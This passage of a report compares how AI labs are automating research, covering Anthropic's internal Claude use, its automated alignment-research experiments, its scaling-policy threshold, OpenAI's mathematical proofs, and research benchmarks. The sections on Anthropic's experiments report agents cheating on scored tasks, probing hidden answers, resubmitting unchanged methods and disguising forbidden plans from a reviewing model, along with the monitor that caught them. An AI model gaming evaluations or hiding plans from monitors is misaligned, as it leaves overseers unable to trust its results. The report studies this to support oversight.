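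The prospectus that Anthropic filed in October 2026, before selling shares to the public, seems to put the aim more strongly. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads "closing the loop" as the core business plan, because the company claims that it will otherwise lose to its rivals. But in an amendment of 2 November, Anthropic said it had no plan to let Claude design and build frontier models without substantial human supervision and understanding, even if this became technically possible, according to 杨 (2026), in *Anthropic：可能很快达到AI显著加速研发的门槛*, a report for the Chinese news site DoNews. The aim is therefore close to OpenAI's latest wording, "under human supervision", though Anthropic, unlike OpenAI, gives no date.

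### How Anthropic's staff use Claude

By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase. The share was in the low single digits before the company released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. The typical engineer now adds eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it counts lines of code regardless of their value. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median estimate was that people produced four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview, then the company's best model, as they would without AI. Anthropic suspects this is also too high, because developers tend to overestimate how much AI helps them.

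Some of Claude's work is notable for more than its volume. When a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, an engineer gave Claude access to the computing cluster and little else. Claude tried one setting at a time until it found the obscure debugging option responsible, and confirmed a fix in about two hours. Anthropic estimates that a person would have needed two or three days.

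Anthropic also repeats one test with every new model. Claude receives a program that trains a small AI model and has to make it run as fast as possible without failing any correctness checks. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times faster on average, and in April 2026 Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. The gain depends on how inefficient the original program was, so this result doesn't mean real training runs would speed up 52-fold. The comparison between models is still fair, since they all started from the same code.

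Claude writes code faster than people at Anthropic can review it, so the delay has moved from writing code to reviewing it. Staff also now come up with far more ideas and tools than the company has the capacity to pursue.

### Can Claude choose the next step?

The speed test does not measure how well a model chooses what to investigate. To measure something closer to judgement, Anthropic reviewed real sessions in which its researchers had worked with Claude on an open-ended problem, and picked out 129 moments when the researcher had taken an unhelpful direction. It showed various Claude models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another Claude, which could see how the session had ended, decided whether the model or the researcher had made the better suggestion. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model of November 2025, won 51 per cent of the time, and Mythos Preview won 64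 per cent.

These were moments when the person was known to have chosen badly, so the figures are weak evidence of who has better judgement in general. Anthropic ran the same test on 127 moments when the person had chosen well, and the models won only about 20 per cent of the time. If every moment in a session were one kind or the other, researchers would have to choose badly more than two-thirds of the time for Mythos Preview to beat them overall. The rise from 51 to 64 per cent is still evidence of improvement, since the models were all tested on the same moments.

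Favaro and Clark argue that AI's weak judgement may not hold it back for long. Ideas as important as the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, arrive years apart. Most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which Claude does well. Even if Claude never learns to choose good problems, each researcher who chooses them can direct far more work than before.

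That is a good argument for some acceleration, but it is less convincing about how much, because computing power still limits how many of the agents' ideas a lab can test, and somebody has to choose which ones.

### Nine agents and a weak teacher

Anthropic has published two experiments that tested whether Claude can carry out a research project on its own. Both concern alignment and have results that a program can score.

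In the first, from April 2026, Wen and colleagues gave agents the problem of *weak-to-strong supervision*, in which a weak model has to teach a stronger one. The weak model stands in for people, who may one day have to supervise AI systems cleverer than themselves. If the student only copies its teacher, it will learn the teacher's mistakes. Researchers hope the teacher's imperfect answers can instead bring out knowledge the student already has.

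The measure of success is the *performance gap recovered*:

(student's score − teacher's score) / (best possible score − teacher's score).

The best possible score is what the student achieves when it trains on correct answers. If the teacher gets 60 per cent of questions right and the student could get 80, a student that reaches 70 has recovered half of the gap and scores 0.5.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days, each with its own workspace, a shared forum for findings and a remote server that scored their attempts. They reached 0.97. Their work took 800 hours of combined running time and cost about $18,000.

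The agents had some advantages over the two people. If the people worked eight-hour days, they put in about 112 hours, a seventh of the agents' total. They were also adjusting other people's methods, while the agents could invent their own. The agents could submit unlimited attempts to the scoring server too, and with enough attempts, some of the gain will come from fitting the test.

Their ideas were still real research ideas. One resembled the text-ordering experiment, except that the agent sorted the examples by the teacher's confidence. The student trained first on the half of the examples the teacher was most confident about, then on all of them at a lower learning rate, so that it learned the reliable patterns before encountering the doubtful ones. This method scored 0.68.

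The methods did not always work outside the original experiment. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the experiment, reports that the best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on programming, neither of which the agents had used while developing it. The second-best scored 0.75 on mathematics but made programming worse. When the team tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system, the improvement was half a point, too small to distinguish from chance. The summary calls this the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues describe it as one of the best, with an original score of 0.78. They suspect they adapted it poorly, because they tried only one simple way of getting the larger model's opinions.

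The agents also cheated. One found that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right, and instructed the student to choose it and ignore the teacher. Others ran the programs they were supposed to judge. Some worked out the hidden answers by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score rose. The team disqualified the entries it caught, but it had not predicted these tricks, and new ones appeared after it changed the rules.

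Wen and colleagues found that agents performed worse when they had to follow a fixed order of work, from idea to plan to code. Without one, the agents ran small tests of an idea before committing to a long experiment. This finding comes from observations during development, not a full comparison, and it contrasts with Sakana AI's emphasis on workflow. The two approaches may still be compatible, since Sakana AI's rules exist mainly to make results trustworthy, and the freedom that helped Anthropic's agents find good methods also allowed them to cheat.

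### Ten faults in smaller models

The second experiment, from August 2026, had stricter rules and a more practical goal. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked agents to train known faults out of small open models. The ten faults they chose included deception, leaking private information and *sycophancy*, the habit of agreeing with a user who is wrong.

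For each fault, four "librarian" agents first surveyed the published methods. Five research agents, all running on Claude Opus 4.8, then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. In each round, an agent wrote a short paper proposing a method. The system locked the paper before training began, so the agent couldn't adjust its reasoning to fit the result. Another copy of Claude read the code and rejected any method that used test data or copied answers from a stronger model. The agent could then train the small model for about half an hour on one GPU.

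A separate program scored the trained model on three to five tests of the fault. For each test, it calculated how much of the gap between the untrained model's result and a perfect one the method had closed, then combined these shares with a geometric mean. A method that closes 80 per cent of the gap on three tests and 10 per cent on a fourth scores 48 per cent, and one that makes no progress on the fourth scores zero. The program also disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

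The share of the distance closed by the best methods ranged from 26 per cent for sycophancy to 96 per cent for *reward hacking*, which means exploiting a measure of success instead of doing the task. Five of the ten results were below 60 per cent. For every fault, the leading method also improved results on a test that the agents had never seen, and the methods chosen for further trials kept their gains on models up to 4.7 times larger. This is better evidence of transfer than the April experiment produced.

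On deception, the agents closed an average of 85 per cent of the distance across several runs, while proposals from six experienced safety researchers closed an average of 20 per cent. Across seven faults, 28 researchers submitted 30 ideas, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea every time, after an average of 6.4 hours. But each researcher had at most eight hours to develop an idea and couldn't revise it after seeing a score, while the agents tried about 150 methods for a typical fault and reported the best. The geometric mean also penalises untested ideas heavily, because failing a single test reduces the score to zero. Chen and colleagues don't treat the result as a direct comparison.

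They also started 30 runs from the researchers' ideas and let the agents choose their own direction in 30 others. The human ideas made no clear difference. But both groups had read the same surveys, and the agents mostly refined published techniques. For sycophancy, 98 per cent of their methods were versions of a published technique. People had therefore already supplied much of the direction through the literature and the choice of faults and tests.

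Chen and colleagues also tested the agents on one of Anthropic's own models. Claude Sonnet 5 had 60 hours to correct an early version of the slightly stronger Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet gone through most of its alignment training. Using about 2,400 training examples, Sonnet 5 closed 65 per cent of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 72 per cent for the released Opus 4.8. Anthropic calls this roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its normal procedure.

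That figure overstates how well the agents did, because Sonnet 5 used Petri, a tool that simulates difficult conversations, to choose the best of more than 50 attempts, and the final comparison also used Petri. In the experiments on small models, Petri was a separate check. The normal procedure also has to deal with far more than ten faults. Still, the result shows that a model can quickly find useful training data for another model's known problems, which would be valuable even if the data replaced only part of the usual training.

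A monitor, also running on Opus 4.8, found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, fewer than the team might have feared after April. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by luck, and in eight it tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer. None of the 39 became a reported result. The count depends on agents writing down what they are doing, which Chen and colleagues don't expect every future model to do.

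### The case for automating safety research

Anthropic's strongest reason for this work is that safety research may otherwise fall behind. If AI speeds up the development of more capable models while people still study their safety at the old pace, each new model will leave more unanswered questions than the last. Wen and colleagues say they have far more promising ideas than researchers to test them. An agent in the August experiment cost about $4 an hour to run, compared with the $150 Anthropic paid its human participants.

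Weak-to-strong supervision was also chosen in the hope that solving it would help with other alignment problems. It has a score, so agents can improve by trial and error, but most alignment problems don't. If agents found a general way to train a strong model with a weak supervisor, people could use it to train better agents for problems that only human judgement, itself a weak supervisor, can assess.

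The April methods have not reached that point, since the one tried on a production model failed to transfer. Chen and colleagues also raise a problem with the whole argument. Their agents could try hundreds of ideas because each took half an hour to train and test, but the most dangerous faults may appear only after a model has worked for days, and may be too rare to measure without many such runs. Feedback is easier to get in capability research, so automation could speed up both capability and safety research and still leave safety further behind.

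An agent that proposes training methods, tests them and keeps the best can also be switched from improving a model's honesty to improving its programming just by changing the tests. Anthropic has released the software for the August experiment so that others can align their own models.

Anthropic's more general defence is that somebody will build these systems anyway. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues for control over the pace of AI development in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), and explains that the risks depend heavily on the choices of the people who build AI. This gives a careful company a reason to be at the front, but rivals that consider themselves careful can use the same argument.

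### A threshold for accelerated research

Anthropic first treated automated research as a warning sign. In March 2025 it divided the AI-research part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, into two levels (Anthropic, 2026). A model would reach the lower level if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher, and the higher one if it could dramatically accelerate progress. Both levels called for stronger safeguards. Seven months later OpenAI announced a very similar pair, an intern and an automated researcher, as goals.

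In February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the lower level, but said that confidently ruling this out required more subjective judgement than the company would like. Two weeks later it rewrote the whole policy, and the current version has no separate threshold for entry-level work.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now has one threshold for automated AI research, which the company can meet in two ways. One is to have models that could "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers" at no more than about five times the cost. The other is "dramatic acceleration", which requires all of the following:

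- Anthropic must "observe or expect double the rate of progress in AI aggregate capabilities". The comparison is with both the rate it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has sustained without such help, over at least three generations of models.
- It must be plausible that the automation of research or engineering accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or computing power.
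- A continuation of the trend must seem likely to bring even greater acceleration.

Doubling the rate means making two years of progress in one. Suppose a lab normally uses 3 times as much computation each year and makes its training 3 times as efficient, for a combined gain of 9 times. At double the rate, its gain in one year would be 9 × 9, or 81 times, rather than 18.

This is a much higher threshold than doubling each researcher's output. Staff who write code four times faster may still wait for the same machines to finish the same training runs. The March 2026 poll could therefore be accurate even if the company is far from the threshold.

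### Meeting the threshold by expectation

Anthropic warned in an amended prospectus on 2 November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it announced in a second amendment that it had met it. The company explained that it was judging by its "overall rate of progress" and the models it expected to build, not by how its current models had performed. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compares the versions and notes that in an assessment dated 9 November, Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two statements are consistent because the assessment concerns a single model, while the announcement concerns the direction of the company's research.

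A good reason to let an expectation count is that a model's test results show how fast research was going when people built it, perhaps months earlier. A company that waited for proof would therefore apply its safeguards late. Anthropic had admitted on 2 November that in the past it had recognised a significant acceleration only after it had happened.

The disadvantage is that outsiders can't check the forecast, because Anthropic has not said which future models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects or when. Some outside evidence supports it. AP (2026) reported that METR, an independent evaluator, has estimated that Anthropic is developing AI about twice as fast as a year ago. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that the models of July had already crossed the threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating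 AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concludes from METR's work that Anthropic has crossed it, which would mean the company did not need to rely on a forecast.

Meeting the threshold doesn't oblige Anthropic to stop, but the policy commits it to plans such as keeping complete records of important AI development and having AI search them for suspicious behaviour by people or models. The policy also contains stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic calls its "north star" but won't promise to follow alone. After the November determination, the company said it was still evaluating the implications, and on 2 December Anthropic (2026) still listed the July version of the policy as current.

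### A risk threshold and a dated goal

OpenAI's milestone and Anthropic's threshold can both sound like announcements that AI has started to do AI research, but they measure different things.

| | OpenAI's automated AI researcher | Anthropic's threshold |
|---|---|---|
| What it describes | A system and the work it can do | Models that could replace the research staff, or a doubled rate of progress |
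| Date | March 2028 | None |
| Can a forecast satisfy it? | No, the system has to exist | Yes, for the rate of progress |
| What should follow | Faster research | Stronger safeguards and reports on risk |

A lab could pass either test and fail the other. If agents did half of the engineering and people still chose every experiment, progress might double without any system that could be called an automated researcher. A lab with a true automated researcher might not double its pace if it had too little computing power to run the experiments.

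The incentives also differ. A company that has promised a product by a certain month has a reason to define it loosely as the date nears, while one whose own rules impose duties at a threshold has a reason to find that it hasn't reached it. Anthropic declared the threshold met before its current models had clearly crossed it, which counts in its favour. But it did so in a prospectus, where, as 杨 observes, warning investors about new safety constraints also supports the company's claim to be technically ahead.

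## Where the programmes differ in scope

OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Sakana AI and Anthropic have all built agents that do research, but the agents do different parts of it and produce different outputs. The table uses the six phases of Epoch AI's taxonomy. OpenAI has sorted its own agents' work by these phases, but the entries for the other labs are an interpretation of what those labs have published.

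| Programme | Fields | Phases that agents do | What people still do | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | AI research first, then mathematics and some biology | Mostly build and run, some of the others, very little of decide | Set priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, decide whether to scale or deploy a system | Code, experiments, proofs |
| Google DeepMind: Co-Scientist | Mainly biomedicine | Design | Choose the question, pick from the list, do the experiments, analyse the data | A ranked list of hypotheses |
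| Google DeepMind: AlphaEvolve | Any problem whose solutions a program can score | Build, run, analyse | Define the problem and the score | A program |
| Sakana AI | Machine learning | Design, build, run, analyse, communicate | Choose the topic and check the results | A paper with a review |
| Anthropic | AI research, with published experiments on alignment | Design, build, run and analyse, within a set problem | Choose the problem and how to score it | Tested training methods, and most of the company's code |

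Co-Scientist handles one phase of research across a wide range of biomedical questions, while Sakana AI's system handles five phases in a single field. OpenAI aims to cover many phases and many fields, although its current definition of the automated researcher covers only AI research. At all four labs, people still choose the research area.

These differences come from two disagreements. OpenAI expects a model that is very good at code and mathematics to become good at other research too, whereas Google DeepMind built Co-Scientist assuming that scientists and laboratories would keep doing most of the work. The labs also disagree about how much support a model needs from the system around it. Google DeepMind and Sakana AI have designed elaborate research workflows, while OpenAI is relying mainly on better models and longer runs.

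### Errors in a long chain

Doug Downey of the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) told Heaven that success at coding may not extend to whole research projects, because a project is a series of tasks and each additional task lowers the chance of getting them all right.

Suppose a project has 20 steps, an agent gets each one right 95 per cent of the time, and any mistake left unfixed ruins the project. If the agent never fixes its mistakes, the project succeeds 36 per cent of the time (0.95^20). Researchers, however, routinely go back and fix theirs. If the agent catches and fixes four in five of its mistakes, only 1 per cent of steps stay wrong, and the project succeeds 82 per cent of the time (0.99^20). If it catches and fixes only half, the project succeeds 60 per cent of the time.

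So a lot depends on how many errors people or automated checks catch, and this varies by field. A failed test exposes many programming errors within seconds, but a wrong assumption about a protein may go unnoticed until the laboratory results come in. *Research with AI Agents* (2026) describes the records of complex agent systems as already too extensive for human review, so people can't catch the remaining errors by reading everything an agent does. People still catch errors at OpenAI, where staff stepped in at least once in more than half of the agents' successful tasks of four to eight hours.

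Ai2 had tested the problem directly in *AstaBench* (Bragg, D'Arcy and colleagues, 2025), which Downey co-wrote. The paper gave agents research ideas in computer science and asked for code, results and a report. The best agents completed about 70 per cent of the steps. At that rate, an agent would have about a 3 per cent chance (0.7^10) of completing every step in a ten-step project. No agent fully completed more than 5 per cent of the projects.

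Scores have since risen. In *Qiushi Engine on AstaBench E2E-Bench-Hard*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested their own research system on the harder version of these projects, which have almost 13 required items on average. Qiushi Engine met 82 per cent of all the items but completed only 4 of the 40 projects (10 per cent) in full. This is close to what Downey's argument predicts, since a system with an independent 82 per cent chance of meeting each item would complete about 8 per cent of projects.

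The missed items make the result look a little less bleak. In 16 of the projects, Qiushi left out repeated runs or statistical tests. A bigger budget might let it finish that work, but until then nobody can tell whether those projects' results are due to luck. A project on extracting medication details from text was closer to Downey's chain. It required two particular language models that were unavailable, and six of its 13 items failed.

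Qiushi could sometimes recover from a long series of mistakes. One project went through 25 rounds of repair and met all 16 requirements. Another went through 22 rounds and met 10 of 15, because the agent was still trying to make the basic system work when it reached its step limit.

### The same models in five sciences

All of the AstaBench end-to-end projects are in AI research, so they provide little evidence of whether skill carries over to other sciences. Terminal-Bench-Science, which Terminal-Bench released in August 2026, is a better test of that. It has 70 tasks that working scientists drew from their own research. Contributors proposed 920 tasks, and reviewers kept only those that were realistic, hard for the newest models and objectively checkable. The best model at launch, Claude Opus 5, solved 30 per cent of the 70.

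Within weeks, two new models had more than doubled that score. The figures below come from Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench-Science* leaderboard. Each is the share of attempts that succeeded, with three attempts per task.

| Field | Tasks | GPT-5.6 Sol (July) | GPT-6 Astra (September) | Claude Opus 5.5 (September) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical sciences | 17 | 31% | 80% | 76% |
| Earth sciences | 8 | 21% | 79% | 62% |
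| Engineering | 9 | 15% | 70% | 63% |
| Life sciences | 19 | 18% | 60% | 54% |
| Physical sciences | 17 | 24% | 59% | 61% |
| All | 70 | 22% | 68% | 63% |

Every field improved greatly between OpenAI's two models, both running in its Codex agent. This fits OpenAI's expectation well, because if progress had been confined to code and mathematics, the top row would have risen far more than the others. It doesn't prove that mathematical skill caused the gains elsewhere, since OpenAI may also have trained the newer model on more biology and physics.

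The life-science tasks also come from the part of biology that most resembles programming. In one, the agent ranks models that make predictions from DNA sequences. In another, it works out from existing images how immune cells are distributed around a tumour. The answers can be checked with a test because somebody has already done the laboratory work.

Models still struggle with messier work. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that in November 2026 the group gave six models real tasks from its own research organisation, and none met the standard it expects of an employee. The six included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two models on Epoch AI's combined index of benchmarks.

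### What the proofs show

OpenAI's strongest evidence for its approach comes from mathematics, where its models have produced results in several specialties. In May 2026 one model disproved a conjecture in geometry, and OpenAI noted that the key ingredients came from algebraic number theory, a distant branch of mathematics. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reported results that summer on sphere packing, error-correcting codes, group theory and quantum games.

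The autumn results concerned more famous problems. On 6 October OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. Many optimisation problems take too long to solve exactly, so programmers settle for approximate answers. The conjecture implies that, for many of these problems, doing even slightly better than the standard approximations is *NP-hard*, meaning that no fast method exists unless a very large class of difficult problems turns out to be easy. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) quotes Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, as saying that the proof introduces a completely new construction.

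OpenAI also settled how fast matrices, the large tables of numbers used throughout computing, can be multiplied. With the method taught in school, doubling the width and height of the tables takes about 2^3, or eight, times as much work, so the method has an exponent of 3. Decades of research had brought the exponent down to about 2.37, and many researchers thought the true limit was 2. In October OpenAI published a method with an exponent of 9/4, at which doubling the size takes about 4.8 times the work. Before the end of the month, the computer scientist Amir Shpilka explained the method for other researchers and gave an explicit algorithm (Shpilka, 2026, *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*). On 24 November OpenAI added a proof that no method can have a lower exponent, which refutes the belief that multiplying matrices could be almost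 as quick as writing them down (Maier, 2026, *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*).

Pachocki told Heaven in March that OpenAI could build an automated mathematician but that this was not a priority. If the autumn results were a by-product of general progress, they support his bet. Outsiders can't be sure of this, because an unnamed internal model wrote the November paper and OpenAI hasn't said how much of the model's training was in mathematics.

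These results are very strong evidence about mathematics. OpenAI released Lean versions of the Unique Games and matrix proofs, so readers can check them without trusting the model. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026) describes an outside rebuild of the November proof, which passed two separate checking programs.

After Lean verifies a proof, a mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem and judge whether the result matters (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Lean also doesn't check whether a result is new. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice president of science, claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by Erdős, but it had only found solutions already in the literature.

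The matrix paper shows how hard it can be to recognise an important result. On the way to its main theorem, the model proved a new lower limit on the work needed to check whether all the items in a list are different. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem*, reports that this settled a question open since the 1970s, and that OpenAI didn't notice until two outside mathematicians pointed it out. The model showed extraordinary mathematical ability, but it didn't do another part of a researcher's job, which is to recognise when a result is important.

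### Why biology is a harder test

A proof contains everything needed to show that it is correct, but a hypothesis about a drug has to be tested in cells and eventually in patients, because the drug can fail even if the reasoning behind it is faultless.

Because checking a proof is quick, a mathematical system can also be useful even if nearly all its attempts fail. If one in a thousand attempts at a problem succeeds, a system that makes 3,000 attempts has a 95 per cent chance of at least one success, and a proof checker rejects the rest. A laboratory that can test ten hypotheses at once, with each test taking two weeks, would need more than eleven years to make 3,000 attempts.

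A model's success rate would be more useful to a biologist than its proof of a famous theorem, which shows only that the model can succeed. OpenAI did measure how often its models solved the geometry problem with different amounts of test-time compute.

OpenAI's best-known laboratory results come from problems where tests are unusually quick. In February 2026 it reported work with Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company, on making proteins without living cells. GPT-5 designed mixtures of ingredients, Ginkgo's automated laboratory tested more than 36,000 of them over six rounds, and GPT-5 used the results of each round to plan the next. The companies cut production costs by 40 per cent compared with the best earlier method, but showed this for only one protein.

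Two months earlier, OpenAI had reported a project with Red Queen Bio, a biosecurity start-up, in which GPT-5 made a DNA-copying procedure 79 times more efficient. Scientists ran the experiments and gave the model the results.

A general model produced these improvements in biology, so the carry-over is not limited to calculations on a computer. But in both projects, the laboratory could measure each attempt with a clear number, and the model could keep adjusting its design. AlphaEvolve improves programs in a similar way. When researchers look for the cause of a disease, they have no such number for most of the project. Co-Scientist's laboratory tests were closer to that kind of problem, but they covered only a handful of drugs.

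Both OpenAI projects also predate the models behind the autumn proofs. The newer models may well do better in the laboratory, but proving a theorem about matrices is weak evidence that they will.

### Does a general model need a special system?

"Purpose-built" has two meanings, one of which is a model trained on the data of a single field. Small models of this kind still do very well in molecular biology. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* describes a genomics model with 200 million parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns in training) that outperformed one with 40 billion. OpenAI has also trained a specialised model, GPT-4b micro, for protein engineering. In 2025 it redesigned proteins for the company Retro Biosciences. These proteins turn adult cells into stem cells.

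Such specialised models are a weak argument against OpenAI's plan, because a general agent can run them as tools, just as a biologist does. The main dispute is about the other kind of purpose-built system, a general model inside a scaffold designed for research, such as Co-Scientist or The AI Scientist.

In 2025, Bragg and colleagues compared the two approaches on all of AstaBench, a set of more than 2,400 problems ranging from literature searches to complete projects. Ai2's purpose-built system, Asta v0, scored 53 per cent. The best general agent, which ran GPT-5 in a simple loop of reasoning and tool use called ReAct, scored 44 per cent. The nine-point gain is useful, but Asta v0 took far more engineering.

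The same tests suggest that the gain might not last. Most of Ai2's specialised agents performed worse with GPT-5, but in the simple loop GPT-5 beat the older o3 by 21 points on the harder complete projects. Bragg and colleagues suggest that OpenAI may have tuned GPT-5 for simple loops and made it less adaptable to other workflows. If that continues, a scaffold that helps a current model could make its successor perform worse.

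By September 2026 the leaderboard for the harder complete projects looked like this, according to Li and colleagues.

| System | Kind | Model | Score | Cost per project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qiushi Engine | Purpose-built | DeepSeek V4 Pro preview | 81.6% | $15.21 |
| ReAct, Ai2's version | General | Claude Opus 4.7 | 65.5% | $11.45 |
| Asta v0 | Purpose-built | Mainly Claude Sonnet 4 | 56.8% | $14.49 |
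| ReAct, Ai2's version | General | GPT-5.5 | 38.8% | $1.97 |
| ReAct, Ai2's version | General | GPT-5 | 38.2% | $0.58 |

A general agent with a newer model overtook the purpose-built system of 2025, and Qiushi, a newer purpose-built system, then overtook the general agent. Qiushi's result is the best evidence so far that a scaffold can add a great deal to a model's performance, because Qiushi probably used a weaker model than the general agent did. On Terminal-Bench-Science, the released version of DeepSeek V4 Pro solved 4 per cent of tasks, compared with 10 per cent for Claude Opus 4.8, the successor to Opus 4.7.

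The comparison is still imperfect, because Qiushi used its own tools and computing environment, and a person chose a working mode for each project. Its final checks also look for agreement between the report, the code and the results, which is what the benchmark rewards. These checks are good research practice, but they may raise the score more than they improve the research. The benchmark is also fairly lenient. A language model marks the work, and an agent that invented its results scored 25 per cent.

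The low scores for the GPT models are also hard to interpret because the agent with GPT-5.5 spent less than a fifth as much per project as the one with Claude Opus 4.7. It may have stopped early, in which case a scaffold that made it keep working could have raised its score without making it any better at research.

Cleaner comparisons, which run one model in two scaffolds, exist for tasks outside research, but their results differ. Snorkel AI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 45 per cent in a minimal scaffold and 44 per cent in Codex on a test of designing software libraries. It also reports that the same model scored 16 per cent in Codex and 8 per cent in ChatGPT on a test of building financial models in spreadsheets. The choice of scaffold seems to matter most when one scaffold lacks something the task needs. Sakana AI's own 70 projects are consistent with this, since all of its coding agents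 had the tools they needed and the choice of model mattered more than the choice of agent.

Scaffolds are also getting much simpler. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, Fujimura (2026) gave an ordinary coding agent written instructions and two "skills", one for finding a research question and one for peer review. In all five runs, the agent chose a question, did the study on a laptop and produced a revised paper without human input on the research. AI reviewers rated the papers at or near workshop level. They read only the papers, so the ratings are no more reliable than Sakana AI's. Even so, Sakana AI needed a tree search and many attempts to get one paper to that level in 2025.

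The parts of a scaffold most likely to last are those that give a model something it can't work out for itself. *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift* (2026) describes a system that consults a record of one researcher's scientific taste, because a score doesn't show which directions are worth exploring. Like Sakana AI's newest system, it is meant to prevent a habit of making endless small changes. A link to an automated laboratory is another example of a part likely to last. A better model could much more easily replace a fixed division of work between a "generation agent" and a "reflection agent".

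Ai2 (2026) reports that AutoDiscovery, a purpose-built system that searches data for surprising patterns, found an unexpected signal in one of the world's most studied collections of cancer data, and that researchers at the health system Providence later confirmed it. Testing whether the purpose-built design made the difference would require giving a general agent the same data and the same amount of computation.

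On this evidence, I think a general model is likely to be enough for most research done on a computer, and that any advantage from a new scaffold will be temporary. I'm much less sure about laboratory science, where the scaffold also has to connect the model to the physical world.

### How to settle the two disagreements

A test of carry-over would need to measure how often a model's hypotheses are true. Researchers could choose open questions in biology and list candidate answers to each. A general model, a group of experts and a random draw would each pick from the same lists, and an independent laboratory would test the picks without knowing how each was chosen. Each method would need about 80 tested hypotheses to reliably distinguish a 40 per cent success rate from a 20 per cent one, whereas Co-Scientist's leukaemia study tested eight single drugs.

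Even a good result wouldn't show that skill in code and mathematics was responsible. To show that, a company such as OpenAI would have to test two copies of one model, one of them with extra training in code and mathematics only. If the extra training raised the success rate in biology, Pachocki would be right about carry-over. If it raised only the scores in mathematics, Downey's doubts would look much stronger. The testers should also record where each project went wrong and whether the agent caught the error. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) points out that a final score can rank systems but can't show where or why a run failed.

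The dispute over scaffolds would be easier to settle. Testers would run the same model on the same research projects in a plain loop and in a purpose-built system, with equal tools, time and money. Experts would check the code and results without knowing which system had produced them. The testers would then repeat the comparison with each new model, leaving the scaffold unchanged. If the purpose-built system's lead shrank every time, OpenAI's approach would be the better one. If the lead lasted through several generations of models, Google DeepMind and Sakana AI would have built something that better models don't replace.

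## Where the programmes differ in timeline

OpenAI is the only one of the four labs to name a month for an automated researcher. Sakana AI has given a date for one step towards it, building its own language model. Google DeepMind and Anthropic have described where their work might lead but have not said when.

| Lab | What it has promised or described | Date | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
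| OpenAI | Automated research intern | September 2026 | OpenAI announced on 6 September that it had one |
| OpenAI | Automated AI researcher | March 2028 | "Strong progress", according to OpenAI |
| Sakana AI | Sawara Small, its first language model | Spring 2027, if all goes well | Not yet due |
| Sakana AI | Agents that improve the models they run on | None | The third of four undated phases |
| Google DeepMind | Co-Scientist connected to automated laboratories | None | People still choose and run the experiments |
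| Anthropic | Claude building its own successors | None ("20XX?") | Anthropic calls this possible but not inevitable |

Anthropic's threshold for accelerated research is not in the table, because it concerns the pace of the company's work and promises no system.

### What a public date commits a lab to

OpenAI will face no penalty if it doesn't have an automated researcher by March 2028, and Altman said from the start that the company might fail. The date is still useful because staff and investors can plan around it, governments can estimate roughly when they would need rules, and outsiders know when to ask for evidence. A company that sets no date isn't necessarily further behind, since the best outside evidence of faster AI research comes from Anthropic, which hasn't set one.

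A target date commits a company only as far as the target is defined. Pachocki's October 2025 prediction, which The Information called "very specific", was specific only about the months. OpenAI published its present definition of the intern in the same post that announced success. As Gear Live (2026) points out, the company set the goal, wrote the definition, took the measurements and judged the result. Its judgement may still be right, but anyone checking it has to look at the measurements.

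### What 3.1 agent-workdays means

OpenAI reported that by mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Before June, agents had run for fewer hours in total than people had worked. The median researcher was using more than $600 of computation a day on agents, and a researcher at the 90th percentile was using more than $7,000. OpenAI calculated these amounts from the prices it charges outside customers, so they don't show what the agents cost the company. It also counted everyone in the research organisation as a researcher, including managers and people who build infrastructure.

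An agent-workday is eight hours of running time, so 3.1 agent-workdays means that agents ran for 24.8 hours for every eight hours that a person worked. That could be four agents running for 6.2 hours each, or little more than one agent running day and night. The figure is an average for the whole organisation, and the heaviest users probably account for much of it. The 90th-percentile researcher spent nearly 12 times as much as the median one.

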